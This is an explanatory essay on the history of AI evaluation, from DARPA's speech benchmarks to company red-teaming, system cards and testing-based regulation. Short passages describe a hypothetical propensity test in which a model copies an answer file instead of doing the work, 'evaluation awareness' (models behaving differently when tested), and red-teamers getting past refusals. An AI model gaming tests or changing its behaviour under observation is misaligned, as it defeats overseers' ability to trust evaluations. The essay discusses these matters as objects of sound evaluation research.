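# From machine learning benchmarks and company red-teaming to AI regulation by evaluation

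## What benchmarks, red teams and capability evaluations are

AI evaluation means measuring how an AI system behaves in order to decide what to do with it. Researchers use it to learn whether a new method beats the old one, hospitals to learn whether a product reads scans well enough to buy, and governments to learn whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. In 2023, governments and the largest AI companies made tests for dangerous abilities their main tool for governing the technology. Other tools were available, and people disagree about why governments and companies chose testing. One explanation, called the continuity argument, is that the field was already testing its models and kept doing so.

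Judging that answer requires distinguishing several practices that are often all called "evaluation". *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) points out that even the EU's AI Act uses the word both for measuring what a model can do and for identifying the risks it poses. Suppose a company called Alder has trained Heron, a general-purpose language model that writes text and code and can operate a computer, and plans to release it in three months.

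### Testing the model

Alder's researchers will already have run Heron on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed task, dataset and scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems. One example is LAB-Bench, which *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes among the tests for misuse. It has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on skills such as interpreting figures and manipulating DNA sequences. Every model is given the same questions under the same conditions, so a difference in score should come from the models, not the test. The design goes back to the speech-recognition tests that DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran in the 1980s.

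The result is a row in a table showing Heron at 71%, its predecessor at 64% and a rival at 69%. Alder prints the table in its launch announcement. The table shows how Heron ranks, but not whether a model that scores 71% knows enough biology to be dangerous. Manheim notes in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that a score of 90% may be excellent or merely good, depending on the test. Whether multiple-choice answers reveal much about laboratory skill is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures.

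Red-teaming is deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm, in order to find weaknesses. Alder might give a dozen chemists, hackers and fraud investigators two weeks to get past Heron's refusals. They write their own requests, reword them based on Heron's answers, and judge for themselves whether those answers are harmful, usually without an answer key. They log the attacks that worked, and Alder's engineers then train Heron to resist them.

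Red-teaming is a good way to find faults, but it is weak evidence that there are none, since a team that finds nothing may have looked in the wrong places. If Heron gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, 500 independent attempts will turn up no dangerous answers about 95% of the time (0.9999^500 ≈ 0.95). *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that the number of clean attempts needed to rule out a harm grows in proportion to its rarity, so a harm ten times rarer takes ten times the testing. Kaur checked eight test suites against this limit and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

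A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. In AI governance the phrase mostly refers to abilities that could cause serious harm, though Burden and colleagues note that businesses also use it for tests of whether a system can take over an office task. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) breaks such a test into parts, and Alder would have to settle each of them. The capability might be breaking into a company's network without human help, and the task might be to steal a file from each of ten simulated networks. Alder must also specify which version of Heron it is testing, which tools Heron can use and how many attempts it gets. The metric is the share of networks from which Heron steals the file. Alder also needs a baseline, because four networks out of ten means little until one knows, for example, that the previous model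 managed one or that a human professional manages nine.

Evaluation results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools or further training. Testers may record four networks when they give Heron a bare prompt, and eight after they spend a month building better tools for the same model.

Some abilities matter only when a person uses the model. Testers measure these with an uplift study, in which they give one group of volunteers Heron and another group an ordinary internet connection, set both the same task and compare the results. Opinions differ on how to classify these studies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* lists them with automated tests and expert red-teaming as the three main methods of testing for misuse, while Carro and colleagues exclude studies of a system's effects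 in real use from capability evaluation.

Alder's own safety staff would run most of these tests, perhaps with a government institute or a third-party evaluator, which is an organisation that tests other developers' models. Alder would then use their report to decide whether to tighten its safeguards. In a company safety policy, a developer publishes which capability thresholds it tests for and what it does when a model reaches one. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a rule requires stronger safeguards. If Alder has set the threshold at six networks out of ten, it would tighten safeguards after a result of eight but not after a result of four. Twelve companies published or updated such policies in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Governments initiated the report, a survey of the science, at their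 2023 summit on AI safety.

A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. Alder's staff might set Heron to repair a program, leave a file of correct answers within its reach, and count in how many of 200 runs the model copies the answers instead of doing the repair. The results are written up much like those of a capability evaluation, but they are harder to interpret. Heron may leave the file alone only because it failed to find it, so a reassuring score may reflect weak ability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) lists this confusion among the common faults of propensity tests, along with asking a model what it would do without putting it in the situation, and using overall scores that depend on which situations the testers happened to include. Models may also behave differently when they can tell a test from real use, an ability called evaluation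 awareness. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common.

### Documents, audits and standards

The public learns of all this mainly through the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, known risks and safeguards. Heron's might contain the benchmark table, a few of the red team's attacks, the network result and a page on the file of answers. Alder's staff write the card and decide what it includes. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) complain that public information of this sort rarely shows outsiders the precise conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

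They recommend audits instead. An auditor examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and gives assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. At Alder, the auditor would ask for the raw logs of the network test, find out who had the power to stop the release and whether anyone consulted them, and check how easily a thief could copy the model. Alder could fail the audit even if Heron did well on every test. The audit report states what the auditor looked at, the conclusions, how much confidence they deserve and the conditions under which they hold. The board may get the full report and the public a shorter version. Elliot Jones told Lawfare that auditors know from the start what they are testing against, whereas an evaluation can be as loose as giving an expert ten hours with the system. Thorough audits of AI developers are still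 mostly a proposal. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, place the best current practice at the lowest and judge the top two not yet feasible.

Ideally, an auditor tests against a technical standard. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) use the US standards agency NIST's definition of a standard as an agreed way to carry out a technical process. Under this definition, experts develop the standard, and a recognised professional body typically approves and publishes it. Most standards are voluntary, so they depend on people accepting how they were developed. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), for example, has rules for voting, balancing participants' interests and handling objections.

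Normally the standard is set before the testing. A cycle helmet maker can't choose the height of the drop test after seeing how its helmet performed. Some regulators also check whether the test itself is sound. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) gives the example of US nuclear licensing, where the guidance covers comparing a computer model's predictions of reactor behaviour with experimental data. The same paper recommends that a standards body set minimum requirements for AI evaluators, covering approved methods, reporting templates and the treatment of uncertainty. For now there is little agreement on which evaluation suits which purpose, and Abdu and Jacobs argue that evaluations have become a substitute for the missing standards. Alder is largely free to choose the ten networks, the month of elicitation and the threshold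 of six.

### What else a government could do

A government worried about Heron could start with measures other than tests. It could require Alder to get a licence before training or releasing the model. It could make Alder liable for harm Heron causes, with courts awarding damages. It could limit computing power, either by capping how much a company may use to train a model or by imposing duties on companies that use more than a certain amount. Rules on how a company manages safety would require Alder to secure the model, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents, regardless of Heron's test scores. Monitoring after release would track how people use the model and what goes wrong.

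Governments can combine these with testing, for example by making a licence depend on a test result. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) want evaluation, which today is often a one-off technical exercise, to be continuous and grounded in law. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that policymakers supplement thresholds of computing power or benchmark performance with evidence about a company's governance and whether outsiders can check its claims. Testing can govern conduct only if some rule attaches consequences to the results because, as Manheim points out, information that changes nobody's conduct is, in a formal sense, worthless.

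### The continuity argument

Testing took the lead in 2023 among the many governance tools available. The continuity argument is that evaluations became the main tool largely because they extended what AI developers already did. This argument combines four claims, each of which can be true or false independently of the others.

One is the historical claim that the methods carried over. If so, the dangerous-capability tests of 2023 should share staff, scoring habits and document formats with earlier benchmarks and red teams, and official papers should refer back to them. Borrowing from outside the field would count against the claim, and there was some. Uplift studies follow the pattern of randomised trials in the clinical and social sciences. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, based the levels in its safety policy on biosafety levels, as *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025)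 mentions. The survey by Burden and colleagues gives mixed evidence. They sorted more than 125 papers on AI evaluation and put 57% of them under benchmarking and only 10% under a separate safety tradition, "evals", which includes red-teaming. Benchmarking compares systems on fixed questions with right answers, while evals look for the worst case, often through live probing that a person judges. Yet the developers of leading models commonly use both, and some tests belong to both traditions. The sample leans towards recent work, so it can show that the traditions resemble each other but can hardly show that one came from the other.

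The claim also holds that evaluations cost the companies little compared with the other instruments. A refused licence could cost Alder all of Heron's revenue, while a round of testing could cost some salaries and take a few weeks. Small testing budgets would support the claim, as would launches that went ahead on schedule whatever the tests found. Yew and Judge quote Anthropic's assurance in 2023 that its new policy would "not alter current uses of Claude", and *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* says its author knew of no model that an outside evaluation had blocked, postponed or constrained before release. Delayed launches, withheld models and expensive safeguards would weaken the claim. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Running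 a test and acting on its result have very different costs, so the claim could be true of running tests without being true of acting on them.

Another part of the argument is that testing let companies shape the standards. A regulator who adopts an existing practice also adopts the choices of the people who built it, and Abdu and Jacobs observe that the firms that make and sell AI are key players in designing its evaluations. Yew and Judge go further and argue that evaluations steer regulators towards voluntary rules that industry controls. Evidence for company influence could come from the wording of official texts, the funding of evaluators, and any legal threshold that matches one a company had already picked. Rules that passed despite company opposition would be evidence against it, as would tests that government scientists designed on their own. A commenter on *Why AI evaluation regimes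 are bad* instead expected existing evaluators to make binding law easier to pass, because legislators would only need to make their use compulsory. Company influence alone also doesn't show that testing was the cause, because much of the technical expertise was inside the companies and officials would have needed it to run a licensing scheme too.

The hardest claim to establish is that familiar tests hid some risks from policymakers. It requires showing that policymakers overlooked a risk because the tests missed it, and not because they thought it unlikely or had never heard of it. Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, argue that models can get better at benchmarks without becoming safer in real use, so that oversight ends up measuring the ability to pass tests. Evidence of an effect on policymakers would include officials who took a good result as proof of safety, or successive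 drafts of a law that dropped the risks for which there was no test. Evidence that officials knew of the gaps and discussed them would count against the claim. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues, writing with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, had warned in print that testing before release could miss dangerous capabilities. That warning does not show what policymakers understood in 2023, when they made the choice.

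## How machine learning came to measure progress by benchmarks, 1985 to 2021

Benchmarking is the oldest of the practices that, according to the continuity argument, carried over into AI governance. Researchers adopted it in the 1980s because their funders had stopped trusting them.

Much of the distrust goes back to John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive who had supervised the team that built the first transistor. In 1966 he chaired a committee on machine translation for the US National Academy of Sciences. Its report diplomatically recommended spending "hardheadedly" on realistic, fairly short-range goals, but funders took it as a reason to stop. According to *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works* (Liberman, 2015), US funding for machine translation then stayed at zero for more than twenty years.

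In a 1969 letter on speech recognition, Pierce compared the field's appeal to investors with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and described most of its researchers as mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers. His underlying complaint was that a typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and produced no knowledge that the next researcher could use. "The work has been an experience, not an experiment," Pierce wrote. DARPA then spent three years trying to make computers understand speech with the AI methods of the day, and gave up in 1975.

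In the rest of AI, DARPA funded research generously and checked very little. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace this to a policy of funding people instead of projects, under which MIT received $2.2 million in 1963. Programme managers often couldn't judge the work technically, and grantees had an unspoken rule against embarrassing one another in front of the managers. The managers therefore relied on what one history calls "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" at presentations.

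AI funding ran out after the boom in expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from facts and if-then rules entered by hand. Companies sold expert systems for jobs as hard as medical diagnosis, but the programs broke easily. One diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because nobody had entered the link between the disease and the patient's sex. By the late 1980s, AI start-ups were closing and grants without conditions were no longer available.

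### The common task framework

In 1985 DARPA was considering funding speech research again, on a small budget, and wanted to see what the money bought. Accounts differ on who came up with a way to do this. Koch and Peterson credit Allen Sears, a programme manager, with the proposal, and Charles Wayne, who had just moved from the National Security Agency, with organising the first competition. Liberman credits Wayne with the idea. DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of a March workshop, names Commander Sears as manager of the speech programme, so Sears was at least in charge when the testing began.

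The result was the common task framework, which Liberman describes. DARPA consulted the researchers on a narrow task, such as transcribing spoken questions, then published a detailed definition of the task and a scoring plan. Every team received the same recordings and transcripts for training, plus a set for practice runs. The National Bureau of Standards (NIST from 1988) wrote scoring software, gave it to everyone, and held back other recordings for the tests. For each test, the teams ran their systems on held-back recordings and the software counted the mistakes. The teams then met, and each had to explain its methods to DARPA and to its rivals.

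This dealt with most of Pierce's objections. A slick demonstration could not win, because a neutral body set the test on data that everyone shared. The winners also had to explain their methods, so the losing entrants learned from them.

The reason for holding data back is statistical. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat a benchmark score as an estimate. What one wants to know is a system's expected error, its average over all the cases it might meet. What one has is its average error on a sample:

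average error = (sum of the errors on each test case) ÷ (number of test cases)

The sample is a good guide to future performance if it is large enough, its cases are drawn independently from the same source as future cases, and the system is independent of the sample. A system trained on the test sentences does not meet the last condition, so its score reflects memory as well as skill.

Researchers complained, and one compared the experience to being back in first grade. Many changed their minds because the software let a team change its system, score it, keep the change if the number improved, and repeat. Liberman recalls that people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour, and many groups joined without funding. Liberman is an enthusiast, but his count of conference papers is hard to dispute. At a 1983 conference on applied language processing, none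 of the 34 presentations used a published dataset or a formal metric. At a leading conference in the field in 2010, all 274 used published data and published evaluation methods.

### The speech tests of 1987 and 1988

The first task came from the US Navy. Systems had to transcribe questions and commands that an officer might put to a database about ships, and the vocabulary was about 1,000 words. *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (Jelinek, 2009) lists example sentences, including "How many ships were in Galveston May 3rd?"

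Suppose a system transcribes that question as "How many of ships were Galveston May first". The correct transcript, with the date written out, has eight words. The system has inserted "of", deleted "in" and substituted "first" for "third". The word error rate is

(substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ (words in the correct transcript)

which here is 3 ÷ 8, or 37.5%. Six of the eight words are right, so the share of words correct is 75%. That figure is kinder because it ignores insertions.

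David Pallett ran the tests at the Bureau of Standards. Pallett (1988), in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*, gives figures typical of the best results of October 1987: 2.5% substitutions, 2.5% insertions and 1.5% deletions, for a word error rate of 6.5%. These systems had the help of a grammar, which limits the words that may follow one another. Without one, the poorest results were nearer 78%, 75% and 1.5%, an error rate of about 155%. (Insertions can push the rate above 100%.)

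The measure counts every word error equally. Writing "first" for "third" gives the officer the wrong day and dropping "the" usually changes nothing, but each counts as one error. Pallett knew this and allowed labs to report the harmless errors separately as a supplement to the main score.

Two speech recognition systems competed in 1987. Carnegie Mellon University's relied on knowledge that people had written down. Its pronunciation dictionary alone used more than 150 rules, many about how sounds change next to one another. BBN, a Massachusetts research company, used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of hidden states, roughly the sounds of a word. Each state produces a stretch of audio with a certain probability. These probabilities come from transcribed recordings, and the program searches for the words most likely to have produced the audio. Linguists had dismissed this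 approach as "dumb engineering". In Koch and Peterson's account, BBN surprised everyone by finishing slightly ahead. A year later DARPA invited five more teams, and the statistical approach won decisively.

The test records complicate this account. BBN reported results on 100 sentences from four speakers whose voices its system had trained on. About a month later, Carnegie Mellon reported results on a different 100 sentences, from ten speakers whose voices its system had not trained on, which is a harder problem. Pallett (1987), in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, adds that each lab could use its own scoring software and had considerable freedom in choosing a grammar. A slight lead under those conditions means very little. Shared scoring software was available in time for October 1987, but the two kinds of system did not take the same test until June 1988, when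 both were tested on 300 sentences from twelve speakers. The number of teams doesn't match either, since NIST names four labs in the tests up to 1988, too few to include five newcomers.

Statistical methods probably deserved to win anyway. By April 1988 Carnegie Mellon was reporting results for Sphinx, a new system built on hidden Markov models. That a rival changed its method is better evidence for the statistical approach than the 1987 margin.

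BBN also helped to write the test. *Combining Multiple Knowledge Sources for Continuous Speech Recognition* (Schwartz, Barry and colleagues, 1989), BBN's final report to DARPA, describes how the company composed sentences after long discussions with Navy staff, turned them into patterns and generated about 2,850 more. BBN then derived the standard test grammars from the same patterns. Under the loosest grammar, any of the 1,000 words could follow any other. The tightest left an average of about ten choices at each step, and an intermediate one left about 60. Both labs had the full list of sentences before March 1987, and Pallett notes that some of their grammars fitted that list, including the test sentences.

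When BBN tried the 60-choice grammar on independent sentences, the error rate was 22%, partly because people used word pairs that the grammar forbade. A statistical grammar of similar difficulty, which ruled nothing out, reduced the error rate to 10%.

The Bureau was still learning how to run the tests. For October 1987 it reused some sentences because BBN's system had had trouble with them in March, hoping to show progress. Pallett later conceded that this biased the scores downwards. The Bureau was independent, but much of its expertise came from the groups it tested, and its scoring software combined code and ideas from BBN, Carnegie Mellon, Texas Instruments and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory.

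### From speech to images and language

Competitions spread from speech to document search and computer vision. In 1993, researchers at Bell Labs reworked a NIST collection of handwritten digits into MNIST, a public benchmark in which a program must identify the digit in a small greyscale image. MNIST became a common test for new methods. Freiesleben and Zezulka put current accuracy at about 99.87%, or about 13 mistakes on its 10,000 test images, and the field now regards the benchmark as solved.

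ImageNet was much harder. Its makers paid online workers to label about 1.3 million photographs, and from 2010 they ran a yearly contest in which programs had five guesses, from 1,000 categories, at the main object in a picture. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, missed with all five guesses on 15.3% of the test pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The gap of almost 11 percentage points was very large for a field in which, as Liberman puts it, a 1% improvement was a reason for champagne.

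Koch and Peterson stress that little of this came from new theory. AlexNet had nearly the same design as a network from 1989, but it ran on graphics cards, which allowed it to have 60 million adjustable parameters instead of about 10,000. Research on neural networks began to grow rapidly the following year.

Language researchers then wanted a test of broad ability. In 2018, a group led from New York University released GLUE, which combined nine existing tasks, including judging whether a film review is positive and whether one sentence follows from another. A model's score was its average across the tasks. Models passed the human baseline of 87.1 in little more than a year. The group had already prepared SuperGLUE, with eight harder tasks and a human baseline of 89.8, and models passed that in early 2021.

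The speed at which new benchmarks were beaten unsettled people in the field. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 26 language researchers, one of whom recalled that the field had spent about twenty years working towards good scores on labelling parts of speech. Newer benchmarks lasted a few years, or even months. Most of the interviewees who spoke of "solving" a task hedged when pressed, saying that a dataset could be solved but that the problem behind it rarely or never was.

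Over the same years the US government lost its place as the organiser of contests. Conferences began to run them without DARPA or NIST, sometimes with prize money, and companies such as Netflix and Yelp paid for their own. After 2012 Google and Facebook, which had the data and computers that large networks needed, hired leading researchers and published datasets. Koch and Peterson quote Ken Church, who had run language research at the Chinese company Baidu, as saying that "NIST no longer matters", and cite earlier work which found that industry and elite universities produce most of the benchmarks in wide use.

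Withholding test answers also became less common, though unevenly. The ImageNet contest and GLUE kept their answers on a server that scored the predictions teams submitted. MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures that appears in more than 15,000 papers, both included the answers with their images. Even for ImageNet, many researchers came to report results on a public validation set because it was quicker. By 2021 a developer could normally download a well-known test, run it in private as often as it liked and publish the score.

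### What the scores left out

Koch and Peterson's main argument is that benchmarking let predictive accuracy displace the other values by which scientists judge work. In the 1990s accuracy already came first, but researchers valued other qualities too. Reviewers expected learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples, so methods that learned from little data got credit for it. One body of theory favoured algorithms that needed little computation, and another favoured simple models. Decision trees, which people can read, flourished alongside methods that nobody could interpret.

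After 2012, tables listing only accuracy largely replaced the learning curves. The safest way to publish was to improve the best current system slightly, and the most reliable way to improve a neural network was to make it bigger. Koch and Peterson checked this account against 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018 and found that work on deep learning rose sharply in 2013, while work on rival approaches stayed roughly level even though the field was growing fast.

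The count shows the narrowing, but it can't show that benchmarks caused it. Graphics cards and huge datasets arrived at the same time and helped neural networks far more than their rivals, so researchers might have converged on them under any system of evaluation. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of the paper, describes a symbiosis: benchmarks rewarded the accuracy at which large networks excelled, and the networks' opacity made it harder to judge them in other ways. This is more plausible than influence in only one direction. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, defended giving up explainability for accuracy. He compared sticking to methods one can explain with looking for lost keys under the street light.

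Gururaja and colleagues found a similar division among their interviewees. Some said DARPA's demand for yearly metrics had deprived unproven ideas of funding, including neural networks before 2011. Others said that comparing results had brought people together and eliminated techniques that had survived only because they were elegant.

In 2021 Deborah Raji, Emily Bender and colleagues criticized the claims people made from benchmark scores. Their paper, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, takes its title from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. They argue that researchers treated ImageNet as a measure of vision in general and GLUE as a measure of language understanding in general, even though people had chosen the categories and tasks, often because the data was available, and no finite collection can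 represent everything a person can see or say. They recommend using benchmarks only for specific, stated purposes, alongside other methods such as audits and the study of individual errors.

On Freiesleben and Zezulka's account, a score on ImageNet's test pictures supports a conclusion about new pictures from the same source, provided the statistical conditions hold. Conclusions about other collections of pictures require further evidence, and conclusions about image recognition itself require an argument about what image recognition is. Researchers often drew the broadest conclusion directly from the score.

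In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, accepts nearly all of these criticisms and asks why benchmarks worked anyway. By the textbook they should have failed, because machine learning researchers put test data on the internet that statisticians would have kept secret.

Hardt answers that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another even though the scores do not. Models that do better on CIFAR-10 mostly do better on ImageNet, and models that do better on ImageNet do better on many other datasets. The most striking evidence is ImageNot, a dataset that researchers built from noisy web data to be as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything but size. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

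This is a good defence of benchmarks as a way to choose between methods, which is what DARPA wanted from them. It doesn't answer Raji and colleagues' objection, since a reliable ranking doesn't show how well the best model understands language. It also gives regulators little reassurance, because a capability threshold is an absolute level, and by Hardt's account absolute levels don't carry over.

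Hardt argues that even the rankings have become less stable now that benchmarks combine many tasks. Suppose a benchmark ranks models by how often each one beats the others. Model A beats model B on the first of two tasks and loses to it on the second, so they tie. If a weaker model, C, is added and comes last on the first task but between B and A on the second, A wins two of its four comparisons and B wins three, which puts B ahead although neither A nor B has changed.

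### A check by the people who paid

In the 1980s, researchers took up testing because DARPA, a US government agency, made it a condition of a grant, which is the reverse of the influence the continuity argument describes. A talk abstract published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011) describes DARPA's method as having begun as "an attempt to ensure against fraud". Bill Highleyman had already set out much of the idea of a shared test in a 1959 thesis on recognising handwritten characters, and had mailed his data to other researchers. But few people worked that way until DARPA had money to offer and a reason to worry about fraud.

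By 2021 a government could have continued either of two traditions. In the DARPA tradition, a public body chose the task, fixed the scoring and withheld the test questions. In the other, which most AI developers followed, a company chose from public tests, ran them itself and decided which results to publish. Officials who adopted the second tradition would have got benchmarks without the outside examiner that had made them credible to a sceptical funder.

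Bringing back the examiner would not have been enough to restore the old arrangement, because DARPA's power over the labs came from their need for its money. By Koch and Peterson's figures, the US government spent a little over $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion. A company that pays for its own research can ignore a bad score unless its customers care or the law attaches consequences to it.

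## How AI companies took up red-teaming and system cards, 2018 to 2022

In 2018 the large AI companies paid for most of their own research, and no law required them to test their models for harm. Over the next four years, several began testing anyway and published some of their findings. They called the practice red-teaming, a military term that came to them through computer security.

### From war games to chatbots

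*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of red-teaming back hundreds of years, to warfare and religion, and the name to the US military of the 1960s. In military exercises, a red team worked out what the Soviet Union would do, while a blue team played the United States.

Computer security specialists adapted the exercise to companies. A bank, for example, hires a team to behave like criminals who want its customer records. The team may look for a flaw in the software, phone an employee and pretend to be from the IT department, or follow someone through a locked door. The two sides agree beforehand which systems and methods are off limits, how long the exercise will last and whom to call if something breaks. Afterwards the bank learns how the team got in and whether anyone noticed. Feffer and colleagues repeat security researchers' warning that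 such an exercise "is not an audit", because people who treat it as one may share less about their weak points.

AI companies used the term "red-teaming" more narrowly than security practitioners did. In the best-known exercises of 2022, attackers typed requests to a model and succeeded if it produced something it shouldn't. They did not try to steal the model or fool the company's staff. The attackers included contractors on piece rates, invited experts and other language models. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticizes this focus on flaws in models as a break with decades of security practice. It also recalls that when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew about red-teaming unless they had worked in the military or in cybersecurity. For the continuity argument, this means that red-teaming was a recent import to AI, unlike the older practice of benchmarking.

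### Model cards

The practice of publishing a document with a model is slightly older. Mitchell and colleagues, a group mostly at Google, proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) describes a model card as a short record of a page or two. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) counts nine sections, including training data, test data, metrics and ethical considerations.

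In the proposal, Mitchell and colleagues mainly asked developers to break down their results by group, because a single score can hide poor performance on some groups. For example, if nine in ten test photographs show younger adults, a program that detects smiles could be correct on 95% of all the photographs and 97% of those showing younger adults, but only 77% of the rest. They wrote one of their two sample cards for a smile detector and the other for a program that flags abusive comments.

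"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposed the cards as a way to help buyers compare models and to help policymakers and regulators know what to ask. The developer would still write the card, though, and choose which groups and metrics it covered.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company had trained four versions, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. It published only the smallest because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media. It released the second version in May, the third in August and the largest in November.

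*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI monitored for misuse of GPT-2 during those nine months. Its staff divided possible abusers into people with little skill, people who could program something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as those working for states. They watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Some people there discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI thought press coverage had prompted the discussion. The monitoring found a few explicit plans for misuse but no actual misuse. It could not cover the state-backed groups, which were the most likely to have both the means and a motive, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other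 language models.

Four outside institutions studied the larger versions of GPT-2 before their release. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had GPT-2 continue a real *New York Times* article from its first paragraph or two, picked the most readable results and showed them to readers. Readers judged stories from the second-smallest version credible about 66% of the time and stories from the two largest versions credible about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the real article. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing and found that it quickly picked up each ideology. OpenAI built a detector that recognised the largest version's text with about 95% accuracy, in a test where guessing would score 50%.

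The Cornell study was close to what people now call a capability evaluation, and it used a real newspaper article as the baseline. The result was not reassuring, but OpenAI released the model anyway, citing the lack of misuse, the benefits people were already getting and what it had learned from its partners. Withholding the model would have achieved little by then, because another group had already published a similar one, partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI also wrote that any misuse it found would affect the timing of its releases, which was a much looser commitment than a capability threshold.

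Researchers argued about the release, but the method stayed in use. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that some still recommended it, and that Stability AI tried it in 2022 with the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose files leaked 12 days after the company first offered access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long report from Stanford, warns that if the developer decides who gets early access, testers may worry about losing it when they share unflattering results. The Stanford report suggests that a neutral board should choose the testers, whereas OpenAI had chosen its own.

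### The 2020 proposal for red teams and bounties

A year later, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) argued for making such tests routine. Its 59 authors worked at OpenAI, Google, universities and policy institutes. By then more than 80 organisations had published ethical principles for AI, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether anyone followed them, and critics spoke of "ethics washing". The report proposed that developers make verifiable claims, meaning statements that evidence could show to be false. For example, outsiders can check a developer's statement that ten outside chemists tested its model for a month and reported particular findings, but they can't check "We take safety seriously" in the same way.

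Four of the report's ten recommendations concern institutions: developers should run red-team exercises, pay bounties and share information about incidents, and a task force should study how to organise and fund third-party audits. The report still used security's broad definition of red-teaming, a search for flaws in "a plan, organization, or technical system" by people who think like attackers. A growing number of AI labs already had red teams, but few had much expertise in modelling threats, so the report suggested a community of professionals who would work across companies. It also warned that if these professionals all used the same approach, they might create a false sense of security.

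The bounties copied the software industry's practice of paying outsiders who report security holes. An AI company would pay for evidence of bias or unsafe behaviour, sometimes even when it had no fix, since users benefit from knowing about a fault.

Companies adopted red teams much more readily than audits, which Miles Brundage, the first author, was still recommending in 2026. This isn't surprising, since a red team normally reports to the company, while an auditor gives assurance to outsiders.

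Some of the people who wrote the 2020 report later became important in AI testing. Elizabeth Barnes, then at OpenAI, later founded METR, a third-party evaluator, and Yoshua Bengio led the *International AI Safety Report*. Jack Clark and Amanda Askell, who had also worked on the GPT-2 study, soon moved to Anthropic, where they worked on red-teaming. This is good evidence that people carried the practice forward, although the same people tend to reappear in any small field.

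### DALL-E 2 and its system card

OpenAI combined several of these ideas in 2022 for DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. In February the company invited 23 outside researchers, chosen for their specialist fields, to look for faults, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or could cause harm. In April it gave a limited number of trusted users access and published one of the first system cards, titled "Risks and Limitations".

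The system card described the model, as a model card does, but also covered what OpenAI had built around it, such as filters on users' requests. It listed harms including biased portrayals of people, harassment, disinformation and the copying of trademarks. OpenAI acknowledged that without enough safeguards, people could use such models to make many kinds of deceptive content, which could affect how much the public trusted images in general.

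Some faults were hard to fix without causing others. When OpenAI tried to filter out sexual images, DALL-E 2 produced fewer pictures of women in general. Brundage, by then OpenAI's head of policy research, told a reporter that much of the work was "just being transparent and upfront with users about the remaining limitations".

OpenAI widened access to DALL·E 2 while it continued to make fixes. On 18 May 2022, it reported in its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that users had made more than 3 million images, that it had improved its text filters, and that it would admit up to 1,000 new users a week. It opened a public beta in July, according to its *DALL·E 2* page.

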